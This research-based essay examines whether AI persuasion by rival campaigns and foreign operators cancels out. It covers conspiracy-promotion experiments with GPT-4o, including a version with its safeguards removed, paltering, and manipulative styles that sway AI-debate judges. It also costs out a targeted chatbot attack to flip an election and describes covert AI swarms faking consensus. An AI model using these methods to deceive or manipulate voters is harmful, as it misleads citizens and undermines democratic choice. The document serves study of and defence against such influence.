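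Participants fell into two groups of similar size. One group's views hardly changed. The other group's views changed a lot in the first few messages and then drifted part of the way back, although nobody was arguing against the chatbot. If that pattern holds for politics, rival persuaders would mostly be competing over the second group, and one side's gains might partly fade even if the other side did nothing. But the study doesn't show how participants would respond to a rival. The chatbot always argued against the participant's initial view, whereas in a real contest another persuader would usually be defending that view.

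In AI debate experiments, people read two models arguing for opposite answers to a question. These experiments mostly measure whether people pick the correct answer, not whether opposing shifts in political opinion cancel out. A direct test would randomly assign people to talk to side A's chatbot, side B's chatbot, both in either order, or neither. If A's chatbot alone moved people 10 points one way and B's alone moved them 10 points the other way, researchers could check whether the average opinion of people who talked to both stayed the same. If it did, they could also check whether individuals kept their views or moved in opposite directions.

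### When rivals take turns in power

Persuaders also have to consider what their opponents will be able to do later. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) examines this with a mathematical model of elites who can pay to change public opinion. Kunievsky uses the model, which isn't based on data about voters, to work out which state of opinion would best serve a government if AI made persuasion cheap.

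The model starts with a single elite that chooses between two policies in each period. In a version of the naval-base case, the government decides every year whether to keep the base or close it. Its preference depends on circumstances and can change from year to year. The government needs majority public support for the policy it prefers, but if the public is split exactly 50-50, it can choose either one.

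The government gains a fixed amount from getting its way. The cost of moving opinion is convex, so each additional point costs more than the one before. Suppose the policy is worth 400 and moving opinion by *x* points costs *x*². The government would then pay to move opinion by up to 20 points to win one year's decision, since 20² is 400.

Suppose 62 per cent of the public supports the base and the government wants to keep it this year, but there is an even chance that the government will want to close it next year. Support would then have to fall by 12 points, at a cost of 144, so doing nothing now has an expected cost of 72. If the government instead spends 16 now to lower support to 58 per cent, a reversal next year would cost only 64, and the total expected cost is 16 + 32 = 48. The government can therefore expect to spend less overall if it weakens support for its own current policy.

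The saving arises because the cost of persuasion is convex, so two small shifts cost less than one large one. Kunievsky proves that a single elite with an unlimited future either leaves opinion alone, if persuasion is too expensive, or moves it closer to an even split, where changing policy costs nothing. Cheaper persuasion makes these moves larger. He calls this a "polarization pull", but polarisation here only means that the public is evenly divided, not that the two halves hold extreme views or dislike each other.

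The model can be extended with a rival party, B, that governs every second year and always wants the opposite of what party A would want in the same circumstances. Only the party in power can move opinion. An even split becomes risky for A, because B can take over and get its way at no cost. Support of 62 per cent doesn't protect A either, because B would pay 144 for a result worth 400.

At 70 per cent, however, B would have to spend 400 to overturn the majority and would gain nothing. Moving support from 62 to 70 per cent costs A only 64. In return, A has an even chance of getting a policy worth 400 during B's year in office, an average gain of 200. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-lock" regions. They lock in only part of what A wants, because circumstances may change and leave A stuck with a policy it no longer likes.

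A and B have equal tools and equal turns, but opinion moves from 62 to 70 per cent. So two equal persuaders don't always cancel out and leave opinion roughly where it would have been without them.

Cheaper persuasion strengthens this tendency at first, then eliminates it. If AI cuts the cost of moving opinion to a quarter, B can afford to move it by 40 points, so A has to raise support to 90 per cent to be safe. If the cost falls to a ninth, moving opinion by 50 points costs about 278, and B can profitably overturn even unanimous support, which leaves A with no safe position. In Kunievsky's computer solutions for a long series of turns, opinion can also settle in one-sided positions when costs are high, but when persuasion is very cheap the two rivals drive it to an even split, as a single elite would.

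Opinion is probably harder to lock in than the model implies. The model assumes opinion stays where the last government left it, but most of the AI's effect in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues faded within five to ten months. If A's push from 62 to 70 per cent faded at that rate, support would be back to about 63 per cent by the time B took office. School curricula and state broadcasting, which Kunievsky also counts among an elite's tools, may have more lasting effects than a short chat.

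The assumption that the opposition stays silent also fits poorly in countries where every party can run its own chatbots. It fits better where the government controls broadcasting or can order platforms to remove its opponents' accounts. There, the opposition may be unable to match the government's AI persuasion, even with an equally good model.

### Equal access but unequal use

Both main US parties could buy the same image and video generators before the midterm elections of November 2026, but about 90 per cent of the AI-generated adverts came from Republican-affiliated groups. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections. These figures come from the journalism institute Poynter, as reported by Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

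Earlier counts showed a similar imbalance. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed at least 164 adverts made or enhanced with AI by early September, and the Republican side accounted for most of the adverts and most of the spending. In October the New York Times put the Republican share of the adverts at more than 80 per cent, according to Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Some used AI to show Democratic candidates next to divisive figures in their party, such as Hillary Clinton. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no notice of AI use.

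The Democrats seem to have held back at least partly by choice. Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) reported that they largely avoided fabricated attack videos and were betting that voters' dislike of such material would hurt whoever used it. A democratic government might similarly decide not to run fake dock workers in its own country, even though the intelligence service it faces has no such scruples. The two sides would then make unequal use of equally capable models.

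Unequal use can also result from unequal stakes. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, two sides have equally effective means, but winning is worth 400 to one and 100 to the other. With the difference form and a *k* of 0.04, the first side does best with an effort of about 66, and the second does best by making no effort. The second side keeps a 7 per cent chance of winning, and catching up would take more effort than the expected gain is worth. Ewerhart and Sun's *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* later analysed the same kind of contest with any number of players and found that at most one player makes an effort unless luck has little influence on the result.

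This could easily happen in the naval-base case. The base may be a central concern for the rival state's military but a minor one for the local associations that would have to answer that state's accounts. Even with free access to the same model, the associations could decide that six weeks of arguing with strangers isn't worth their time. In the ratio form, by contrast, neither side gives up completely, because even a tiny effort against an opponent who makes none would win everything.

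The midterm figures measure spending on adverts, not how well the adverts worked. They leave out chatbots that talk to voters and everything else the campaigns did, with or without AI. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that more than half of campaign consultants say they use AI regularly, so Democrats may have used it heavily for work that voters never see. It also points to growing evidence that AI-generated adverts can backfire because Americans don't trust AI. If so, the side that made 90 per cent of the adverts may have gained much less than that share suggests, and some of its spending may have helped its opponents.

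## Does truth give the defender an advantage?

Two persuaders with the same model may not be evenly matched if one of them is right. The hopeful view, that truth will tend to win, has three premises:

1. Evidence exists that would show a false claim to be false.
2. A rival with a capable model will find that evidence and publish it.
3. People who hear both sides will believe the rival.

If all three hold, lying stops being useful once both sides have good AI. But the advantage goes to whoever is right, and that isn't always the defender. In the naval-base case, the government might be hiding a fuel leak that the foreign accounts describe accurately. These conditions would therefore protect the country against false claims, but not against all foreign influence.

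### One model arguing for both truth and falsehood

True claims might have an advantage even when no rival defends them, because there is better evidence for them. In an encouraging early study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 Turbo argue with Americans against a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. But the model never argued for the theories, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would have been just as persuasive if it had.

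Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested both directions in three preregistered experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people whose rating was between 25 and 75. Software randomly assigned them to a version of GPT-4o that argued either for the theory or against it. Belief changed as follows:

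| Model | Participants | Arguing for the theory (points) | Arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at spreading the theories as at refuting them, and OpenAI's safeguards made no clear difference. These experiments had no control conversation, so any general drift in belief would have made the model look better at one task and worse at the other.

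The averages hide a difference in how far individuals moved. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Small shifts were more common among people who heard the case for their theory. Truth may therefore have an advantage in changing minds completely, though Costello and colleagues say this needs more research.

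Other results favoured the false side. Participants thought the model that promoted the theory had stronger arguments, gave more new information and was more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to that model. This may be because they had picked theories they found partly credible, so a model arguing against the theory was also challenging their judgement.

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, found a similar balance in a quiz. Participants answered ten questions with two options each, and the most accurate earned a bonus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random for each question. People working alone got 70.2 per cent right. Accuracy rose to 82.4 per cent when the model argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1 per cent when it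 argued for the wrong one. The 15.1-point loss was not clearly different in size from the 12.2-point gain.

However, people who already get 70 per cent of questions right can lose more accuracy than they can gain. When the researchers left out 12 questions that more than 90 per cent of people answered correctly on their own, the gain grew to 15.3 points and the loss shrank to 10.9. This hints that truth has an advantage on harder questions.

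Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Those with an AI persuader were 79 per cent confident in their answers on average, compared with 67 per cent for those working alone. But the model argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so their overall accuracy was about 69 per cent, no better than for those working alone.

### Misleading people with accurate statements

The best evidence that truth can have an advantage comes from the third experiment by Costello and colleagues. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by more than half but hardly changed its success in refuting them. The instruction also raised the average accuracy of its claims for the theories from 77 to 90 out of 100, as rated by another AI system with web access.

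This is partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points in these conversations. Even when the model did as instructed, it was less effective arguing for a theory than against one.

An AI company could build such an instruction into a chatbot it rents to campaigns, but an intelligence service with an open-weight model could leave the instruction out.

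The instruction also left some of the false side's effect intact. Costello and colleagues point to paltering, or misleading people with true statements. In each experiment, they looked at the quarter of conversations in which the model's claims were most accurate. When the model was promoting a theory, these conversations still raised belief in it by 8 to 13 points.

In the naval-base case, the foreign accounts might report that 14 people living near the base have developed cancer in the past ten years. This could be true, but the accounts might leave out that the rate is the same in the rest of the country. The defender then has no false claim to correct, and has to know what is missing and get voters to read a longer explanation.

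### When competition brings out the facts

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied when competing persuaders will reveal what they know, assuming they can withhold facts but cannot lie. Even one persuader may be enough if the listener is wary. If a used-car dealer doesn't mention a car's mileage, a sensible buyer assumes it is high, so any dealer whose car has lower mileage has a reason to disclose it.

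This works only if the listener knows what the persuader wants and what it could have disclosed. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition isn't enough in general to make up for a less sophisticated listener's lack of wariness, but it can be if the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one side will want to reveal what the other hides.

The fake dock workers in the naval-base case don't fit these assumptions. They can lie, and voters who don't know that a foreign state runs the accounts have no reason to wonder what those accounts leave out.

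Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2017) examines persuaders who choose what evidence to produce and must report it honestly. It proves that competition can bring out less information than the persuaders would reveal if they worked together. Competition is guaranteed not to have this effect, whatever the persuaders want, only if each persuader can supply alone any further information that the group could supply. The same condition determines whether adding more persuaders reliably brings out more information.

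An example adapted from their earlier work on a prosecutor and a judge shows why the condition matters. Suppose voters think there is a 30 per cent chance that the base has polluted the drinking water, and will close the base if they come to think the chance is at least 50 per cent. The rival state's intelligence service pays for a water test through a front group. If the test were perfect, voters would close the base 30 per cent of the time.

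The service can do better with a cruder test that always detects pollution but also gives a positive result in three out of seven cases where the water is clean. Then:

chance of a positive result = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

chance of pollution after a positive result = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough to close the base, so it now closes 60 per cent of the time. Nobody has lied, and the voters, who know how the test works, have reasoned correctly.

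Now suppose the government can commission tests too. Either side can order a perfect test, after which the vote follows the facts and the base closes 30 per cent of the time. The government can therefore keep the chance of closure from rising above 30 per cent, and the service can keep it from falling below that. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can do better, and competition between them reveals the truth.

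But suppose the only useful water samples date from before a clean-up and the front group has them all. The government can't repeat the test, so the chance of closure stays at 60 per cent, however many other groups join the campaign. Giving every group the same AI model wouldn't change this. A capable model can search published records in seconds, but it can't supply water samples or a navy's private accident log.

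### Can people recognise the better argument?

Even if a rival produces the right evidence, people still have to believe it. Costello and colleagues gave a correction to everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, the correction reduced belief by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With the standard model, belief ended up 3.2 points below its starting level.

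This shows that people can quickly give up a false belief that an AI has just given them. But before a second chatbot rebutted the false claims, the researchers told participants that the first AI might have misled them and checked that they understood. A government answering foreign accounts would be an interested party, its answer might arrive days later, and no neutral authority would have told people beforehand which side had been lying.

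AI debate is a harder test because nobody tells the human judge which of the two models to trust. It began as a proposal for supervising advanced AI. If false answers are harder to defend than true ones against a capable opponent, the judge should be able to decide questions that would otherwise be too difficult.

In 2025 researchers asked Americans with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease and about climate change. Some participants questioned two AI advisers that argued opposite sides, while others questioned a single adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. The advisers could draw on reference sources.

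Participants who heard both sides judged about 70 per cent of claims correctly and were between 4 and 10 points more accurate than those with a single adviser. On COVID-19, the advantage of hearing both sides was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Debate also gave people a more realistic sense of how much they knew. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between someone's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says "50 per cent" scores 0.25. The average score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after talking to a single adviser. People still misjudged about three claims in ten after a debate.

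In earlier debates about reading-comprehension questions, non-expert human judges reached up to 88 per cent accuracy. Making the debaters more persuasive helped those arguing for the right answer more than those arguing for the wrong one. The hopeful view predicts this pattern, though in these debates both sides can quote from a text that contains the answer.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already favour, though the judges were AI models, not people. If training gives models mostly accurate views, this would help the honest side, but an attacker could retrain an open-weight model to favour a different view.

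Style can also influence the verdict, whichever side is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. Both debaters had the same facts and were told not to invent any. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement, for instance by making them longer or adding jargon or logical fallacies.

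These changes shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The true effect may be smaller, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge in a preliminary test. They also didn't test debates in which both sides use the same tricks. If the effects cancel out, an honest debater would have to write manipulatively to avoid a disadvantage.

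### Judges who can't tell strong arguments from weak ones

A debate can favour the better argument only if the judge can tell which one it is. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, examined this with AI models as judges. They took 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed, had four models write arguments for both sides, and asked 20 model configurations to decide the cases. Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so a judge whose decisions didn't depend on the advocate would have found for each one about half the time.

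OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, set to do minimal reasoning, sided with the stronger advocate only about 58 or 59 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the much more capable GPT-5.1. This seems to be mainly because it couldn't tell which advocate was stronger, rather than because its judgement was more independent. When the researchers gave the judges a single argument against the verdict they had reached unaided, GPT-5-nano changed its decision 82 per cent of the time and GPT-5.1 only 17 per cent. Swapping the order of the two sides also reversed 58 per cent of GPT-5-nano's verdicts, compared with 17 per cent of GPT-5.1's.

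If some voters are like this, a poll could give a misleading picture of how well the public is coping with rival campaigns. Steady opinion might mean that people are weighing the arguments, or that they are confused by them and would follow whichever side reached them alone.

How judges respond to criticism also matters. In tests on code and logic problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and when the judge responded to criticism by checking the answer instead of trusting the critic. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing. A defender might therefore do better with one objection that voters can check than with a point-by-point reply to 37 claims.

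### Disputes that facts can't settle, or can't settle in time

Two voters could agree on every fact about the naval base and still vote differently because one cares more about the alliance and the other about quiet. Truth gives neither side an advantage in such a vote, but skill in argument still can. In the legal experiment by Suttle and Lillis, the strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and 91 per cent of the time, depending on the judge, although the cases had no agreed right answer. Two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments agreed on the more persuasive one in only 100 of them, against about 90 expected from guessing.

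Other claims can't be checked until it is too late. Schoenegger and colleagues included forecasts in their quiz, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks, and had to wait two weeks to mark the answers. The claim that local rents will rise by a fifth if the base stays is similar, because nobody can test it before the referendum. A rival can point out that the forecast has little support, but that is harder to get across than a plain correction.

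Secrecy can have the same effect as a lack of time. Suppose the foreign accounts claim the ally stores nuclear weapons at the base. The government may know this is false, but the ally might refuse to let inspectors in or discuss what it keeps there. Voters would then have to decide whether to take the government's word for it.

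## Do attention and targeting leave the persuader an advantage?

A good argument has no effect on voters who never see it. Most persuasion experiments avoid this problem by paying people to take part, but a campaign or an intelligence service has to find its own audience. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore separated Zaller's two steps, receiving a message (exposure) and accepting it (acceptance). In its simplest form:

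voters persuaded = people exposed × share of them who change their minds

### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues measured acceptance in two experiments with more than 10,000 people in total. In the first, some participants talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. The chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. Whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or claimed to be human made no clear difference. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds on three different issues.

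The researchers then calculated the cost of exposure. They ran adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with a bot, first without payment and then for $1. They also priced conversations with members of Prolific, a paid survey panel. For comparison, they estimated the cost of unskippable YouTube adverts.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter | Votes gained at large scale |
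|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | $100 | 21,000 (42 million viewers in a month) |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | $74 | No estimate |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000 (advert shown to 130 million adults) |
| Chatbot, Prolific members | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500 (all 110,000 US members) |

The chatbot figures are based on the assumption that 5% of conversations win a lasting supporter. Running the AI model cost only about five cents per conversation, and nearly all the rest of the money was spent getting people to talk to it.

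The chatbot's price advantage over adverts depends on assuming that adverts lose almost all their effect outside the experiment while the chatbot loses none. People watch adverts less attentively at home than in an experiment, so the team asked 12 experts how much of the measured effect would survive in real life. The median answer was 14 per cent, but the team used the lowest, 1 per cent. With the median answer, an advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods. It is reasonable to discount the chatbot's effect somewhat less, since someone who types a reply is paying attention. But the people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the Prolific members did, so counting its full effect is probably too generous.

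Chen and colleagues concluded that scale was the main obstacle. Prolific has too few members to swing a national election, and of 8,253 Meta users who saw the paid invitation, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Other senders might get an even lower response, because this invitation came from a university, which people tend to trust more.

### What has changed since those estimates

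Newer models do better at the second step. In an experiment run in August 2025, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were more persuasive than campaign adverts on the minimum wage as well as on college tuition. On the minimum wage, the chatbots persuaded 13.6 per cent of people, compared with an estimated 5.9 per cent for an advert. The team did not update its cost estimates. If the lasting effect of a conversation has grown by half since the first study, the cost per persuaded voter would have fallen by a third.

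Exposure seems to have improved much less. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million voters the group had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9 per cent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The paid invitation on Meta had the same response rate.

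Another firm, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or roughly one for every hundred texts (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). The firms and groups supplied these figures themselves, and they may not all count conversations the same way. A few people talked to Vector's chatbot for hours. But if one in ten of the Wisconsin conversations changed a vote, the whole effort gained about 1,000 votes. Taylor won easily, so the result can't show whether the chatbot helped.

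Campaigns may also find it harder to get replies as more of them use the method. Jessica Alter, who runs a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain to judge descriptions of campaign contacts. Respondents judged contact by a chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy than contact by a person, and trusted the organisation behind it less. Chatbots were rated worse on five of six measures, the exception being willingness to take part in the conversation. A covert operation could avoid these reactions by having its chatbots pose as human.

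A campaign planner can usually gain more by increasing exposure than by making messages more persuasive. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content. The most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones, and the AI advantages described earlier are smaller still. If an AI is three times as persuasive as a canvasser but the canvasser reaches ten times as many people, the canvasser has the larger total effect.

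### Choosing the time, the place and the voters

An attacker can partly make up for limited reach by choosing where and when to use it. The Wisconsin group did this openly. After seeing that most residents were still undecided less than two months before the vote, it sent its texts in the final weeks and offered to answer questions until election day. Because the effects of a conversation fade, this timing helps an attacker more than a slightly better model would.

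Where a message appears also matters. A text message is private and reaches people directly, without competing for position in a social media feed. If the foreign accounts in the naval-base case post a false claim in public, a local journalist can rebut it, but the government may never learn about the messages they sent a fisherman in a private chat.

The persuader's largest advantage can come from choosing the audience. In a hypothetical election, 10 million people vote and one side leads by 100,000 votes. Each switch from the leader to the rival narrows the gap by two votes, so 50,001 switches reverse the result. If one conversation in ten produces a switch, the attacker needs about 500,000 conversations, with 5 per cent of voters. A defender who doesn't know which voters the attacker has chosen has to offer protection to all 10 million, twenty times as many. At the prices Chen and colleagues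 paid on Meta, the attack would cost between $1.3 million and $1.8 million.

However, the attacker also has to find voters who are open to persuasion, currently support the other side and are willing to talk. If only one person in a hundred replies, 500,000 conversations would require contacting 50 million people, five times the electorate. Contacting every voter once would yield 100,000 conversations and 10,000 switches, a fifth of what the attacker needs. The assumed success rate of one in ten may also be too high. About that share of people changed their stated vote in the Canadian and Polish experiments, but only one in 25 did in the United States. At that rate, the attacker would need 1.25 million conversations.

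The attack becomes more practical as the margin shrinks. With a lead of 10,000 votes, the attacker would need 5,001 switches and about 50,000 conversations. At the same reply rate, that would mean contacting half the electorate. But the attacker can't know the margin in advance, and a one-point polling error would put the estimated lead off by 100,000 votes or more.

The defender can also protect the result without protecting every voter. Suppose the attacker has 600,000 conversations, enough to switch 60,000 votes. If a perfect assistant happened to be present in a fifth of them, it would prevent 12,000 switches, leaving 48,000, too few to change the result. An attacker who could tell which voters had no assistant would avoid this loss by concentrating on them.

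Persuasion aimed at the wrong audience can backfire. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed a budget with chatbots that used accurate information but framed it in moral terms suited to one political side. Participants tended to move towards the view of a chatbot that shared their values. Over half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot favouring higher spending, whose values they didn't share, became firmer in their original view.

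### Does it help to personalise the message?

Knowing whom to contact is different from knowing what to say to each person. The evidence conflicts on whether a model with personal data will find the words that persuade each individual, though many warnings about AI persuasion assume it will.

Targeting has a strong record in advertising. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017) tested adverts matched to people's personalities, which researchers can infer from what users "like" on Facebook. Scientific American reported that in three studies reaching over 3.5 million people, matched adverts drew 40 per cent more clicks and 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones.

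Early work with language models also found gains from personalization. In *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles were more influential than untailored ones. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than the human debaters only when it knew its opponent's age, gender, politics and similar details.

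In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 demographic and political information about more than 8,000 participants. Its tailored messages changed opinions, but not measurably more than its untailored ones did.

Later, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three ways of personalising a whole conversation. They showed the model the person's initial rating and written reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included this information, and used a reward model that took it into account when choosing each reply. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point in any of their studies. An experiment on AI systems that watch conversations for manipulation also found no clear benefit from personalisation. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending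 theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes another study in which customised messages worked no better than a single basic argument.

The results conflict partly because the studies were designed differently. Salvi and colleagues' main result compares a personalised AI with people, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the personal information. Several of the encouraging studies measured how persuasive people found a message, which is a poor guide to whether their opinions change. The advertising studies measured clicks and purchases, which may respond to tailoring more readily than political views do.

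The choice of comparison message can also inflate the apparent benefit of targeting. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared donation appeals tailored to the reader, appeals tailored to somebody else and generic appeals. The mismatched appeals consistently did worst, but the correctly tailored ones beat the generic ones in only one of the two studies. The difference between matched and mismatched messages therefore includes the harm from tailoring a message wrongly as well as any benefit from tailoring it correctly.

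Personal data gives a model almost no advantage in political persuasion on the test most relevant to an attacker, which compares the same model with and without the data and measures actual changes in opinion. A chatbot may have little use for a profile because it can respond to what the person writes. The experiments also used little personal data, mostly demographics and a short statement of opinion. An attacker who had spent weeks befriending a voter, or had stolen her private messages, would know far more, and these experiments can't show how much that would help.

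### False agreement

So far, the attacker has needed each voter to hold a conversation. It could reach more people by letting them overhear one. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that:

- keep lasting identities and memories
- work towards shared goals while varying what they write and how
- adapt to people's responses as they happen
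- need little human supervision
- can operate on several platforms

The fake dock workers in the naval-base case would be a swarm if they also talked to one another. A few dozen might join a fishing town's online forum, complain about the base, disagree about details and gradually come round to voting no. Each comment could be a harmless opinion with no false claim in it, but together they would give the false impression that many independent people agree. Schroeder and colleagues expect this to work because people often adjust their views to their peers' views more than to evidence.

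Hostile comments can mislead a voter who wrongly assumes they are independent. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that most of the town opposes the base or supports it, and considers a hostile comment one and a half times as likely if most people oppose it. One comment raises her estimate that most of the town opposes the base from 50 to 60 per cent. Ten independent comments raise it to 98 per cent, because each one multiplies the odds by 1.5. If a single operator wrote all ten, they are not evidence of the town's opinion, and her otherwise sound reasoning fails because she has mistaken one source for ten.

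A swarm of AI-run accounts would avoid the low reply rates that limit chatbots, since people can read a forum without answering anyone. But it would lack the long one-to-one conversations that made AI so persuasive in experiments, and nobody has shown how far a fake majority in a forum can shift a real vote.

Schroeder and colleagues report that deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which has copied articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI models will be trained on them. But they also cite an earlier mass operation, in which Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the agency's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

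The full swarm is a projection, and the article describes no real operation that meets all five conditions. It says the harms to democracy depend on how platforms, media and governments behave. It predicts that one operator could run thousands of personas, test millions of message variants and immediately use the most effective ones. It also predicts mass harassment that drives critics out of public life, and a loss of trust so widespread that people stop believing real strangers. Some attackers might welcome exposure, because it would add to the confusion.

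*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied groups of people and AI agents that had to agree on a description, varying the share of agents. People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they believed were AI, but this reluctance weakened when agents made up a large share of the group. Suspicion of AI may therefore protect people least in groups with the largest share of agents, although agreeing on a description is very different from choosing how to vote.

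Defenders can't simply answer a swarm of AI agents with one of their own. Schroeder and colleagues propose detectors and clearly labelled counter-messages, but they note that honest groups can't impersonate citizens or exploit their fears, and that platforms often reward outrage more than careful correction.

### What the defender has that the attacker lacks

An assistant that people already use doesn't have to pay for their attention, which is the largest cost of persuasion. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, and they open them for their own reasons. At five cents per conversation, one check for each of the 10 million voters in the invented election would cost about $500,000, less than half of what the attacker would spend. That comparison holds only for voters who already have an assistant and let it read their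 messages. A defender without existing users would also have to compete for attention.

Daily contact may also build trust. The persuaders in the experiments were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI might not keep its advantage over rivals whom the audience knows and trusts. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users form relationships with them, but note that such long-term contact would be expensive for an outside persuader. An attacker can sometimes avoid this by impersonating someone the target already trusts, as the people who cloned the Iranian activist's account did.

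An assistant also has information about its user, but the weak results for personalisation apply to defenders too. If a profile adds less than a point to the effect of an attacker's argument, it may add just as little to the effect of a rebuttal. Information about what the user has read is probably more useful than information about her personality. An assistant with access to the conversation could ask her which of the 37 claims convinced her and check that one, whereas a public fact-checker has to guess which claim to check.

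Finally, an assistant can speak last, by adding a note below each message or going over the main claims with the user on the morning of the vote. Later messages had an advantage in Chong and Druckman's experiments, and the corrections that Costello and colleagues tested were successful, which suggests that speaking last would help. But nobody has tested this against an attacker who can reply to the assistant. The assistant also can't respond to messages it doesn't see, such as a rumour that spreads along the queue at the polling station.

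## Can an assistant that watches a conversation protect its user?

A monitoring assistant is an AI system that reads a user's conversation with another party and warns the user of manipulation. It helps only if its warnings change what the user believes or does. Three experiments from 2026 tested whether they do, and in each, at least one kind of warning made people harder to steer. The drawbacks of warnings when the other party is honest are less clear, because only one of the experiments measured them.

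### How a monitor works

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, used the simplest design. Their monitor is an ordinary language model with about a page of instructions. Each turn of the conversation has three steps:

1. The persuader sends the user a message.
2. The monitor reads the whole conversation so far and either sends the user a private note or stays silent.
3. The user replies, with or without taking the note into account.

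The user makes a decision after the last turn. The monitor can't block or edit anything, and it can't see the persuader's private reasoning, so it has to judge from the messages alone.

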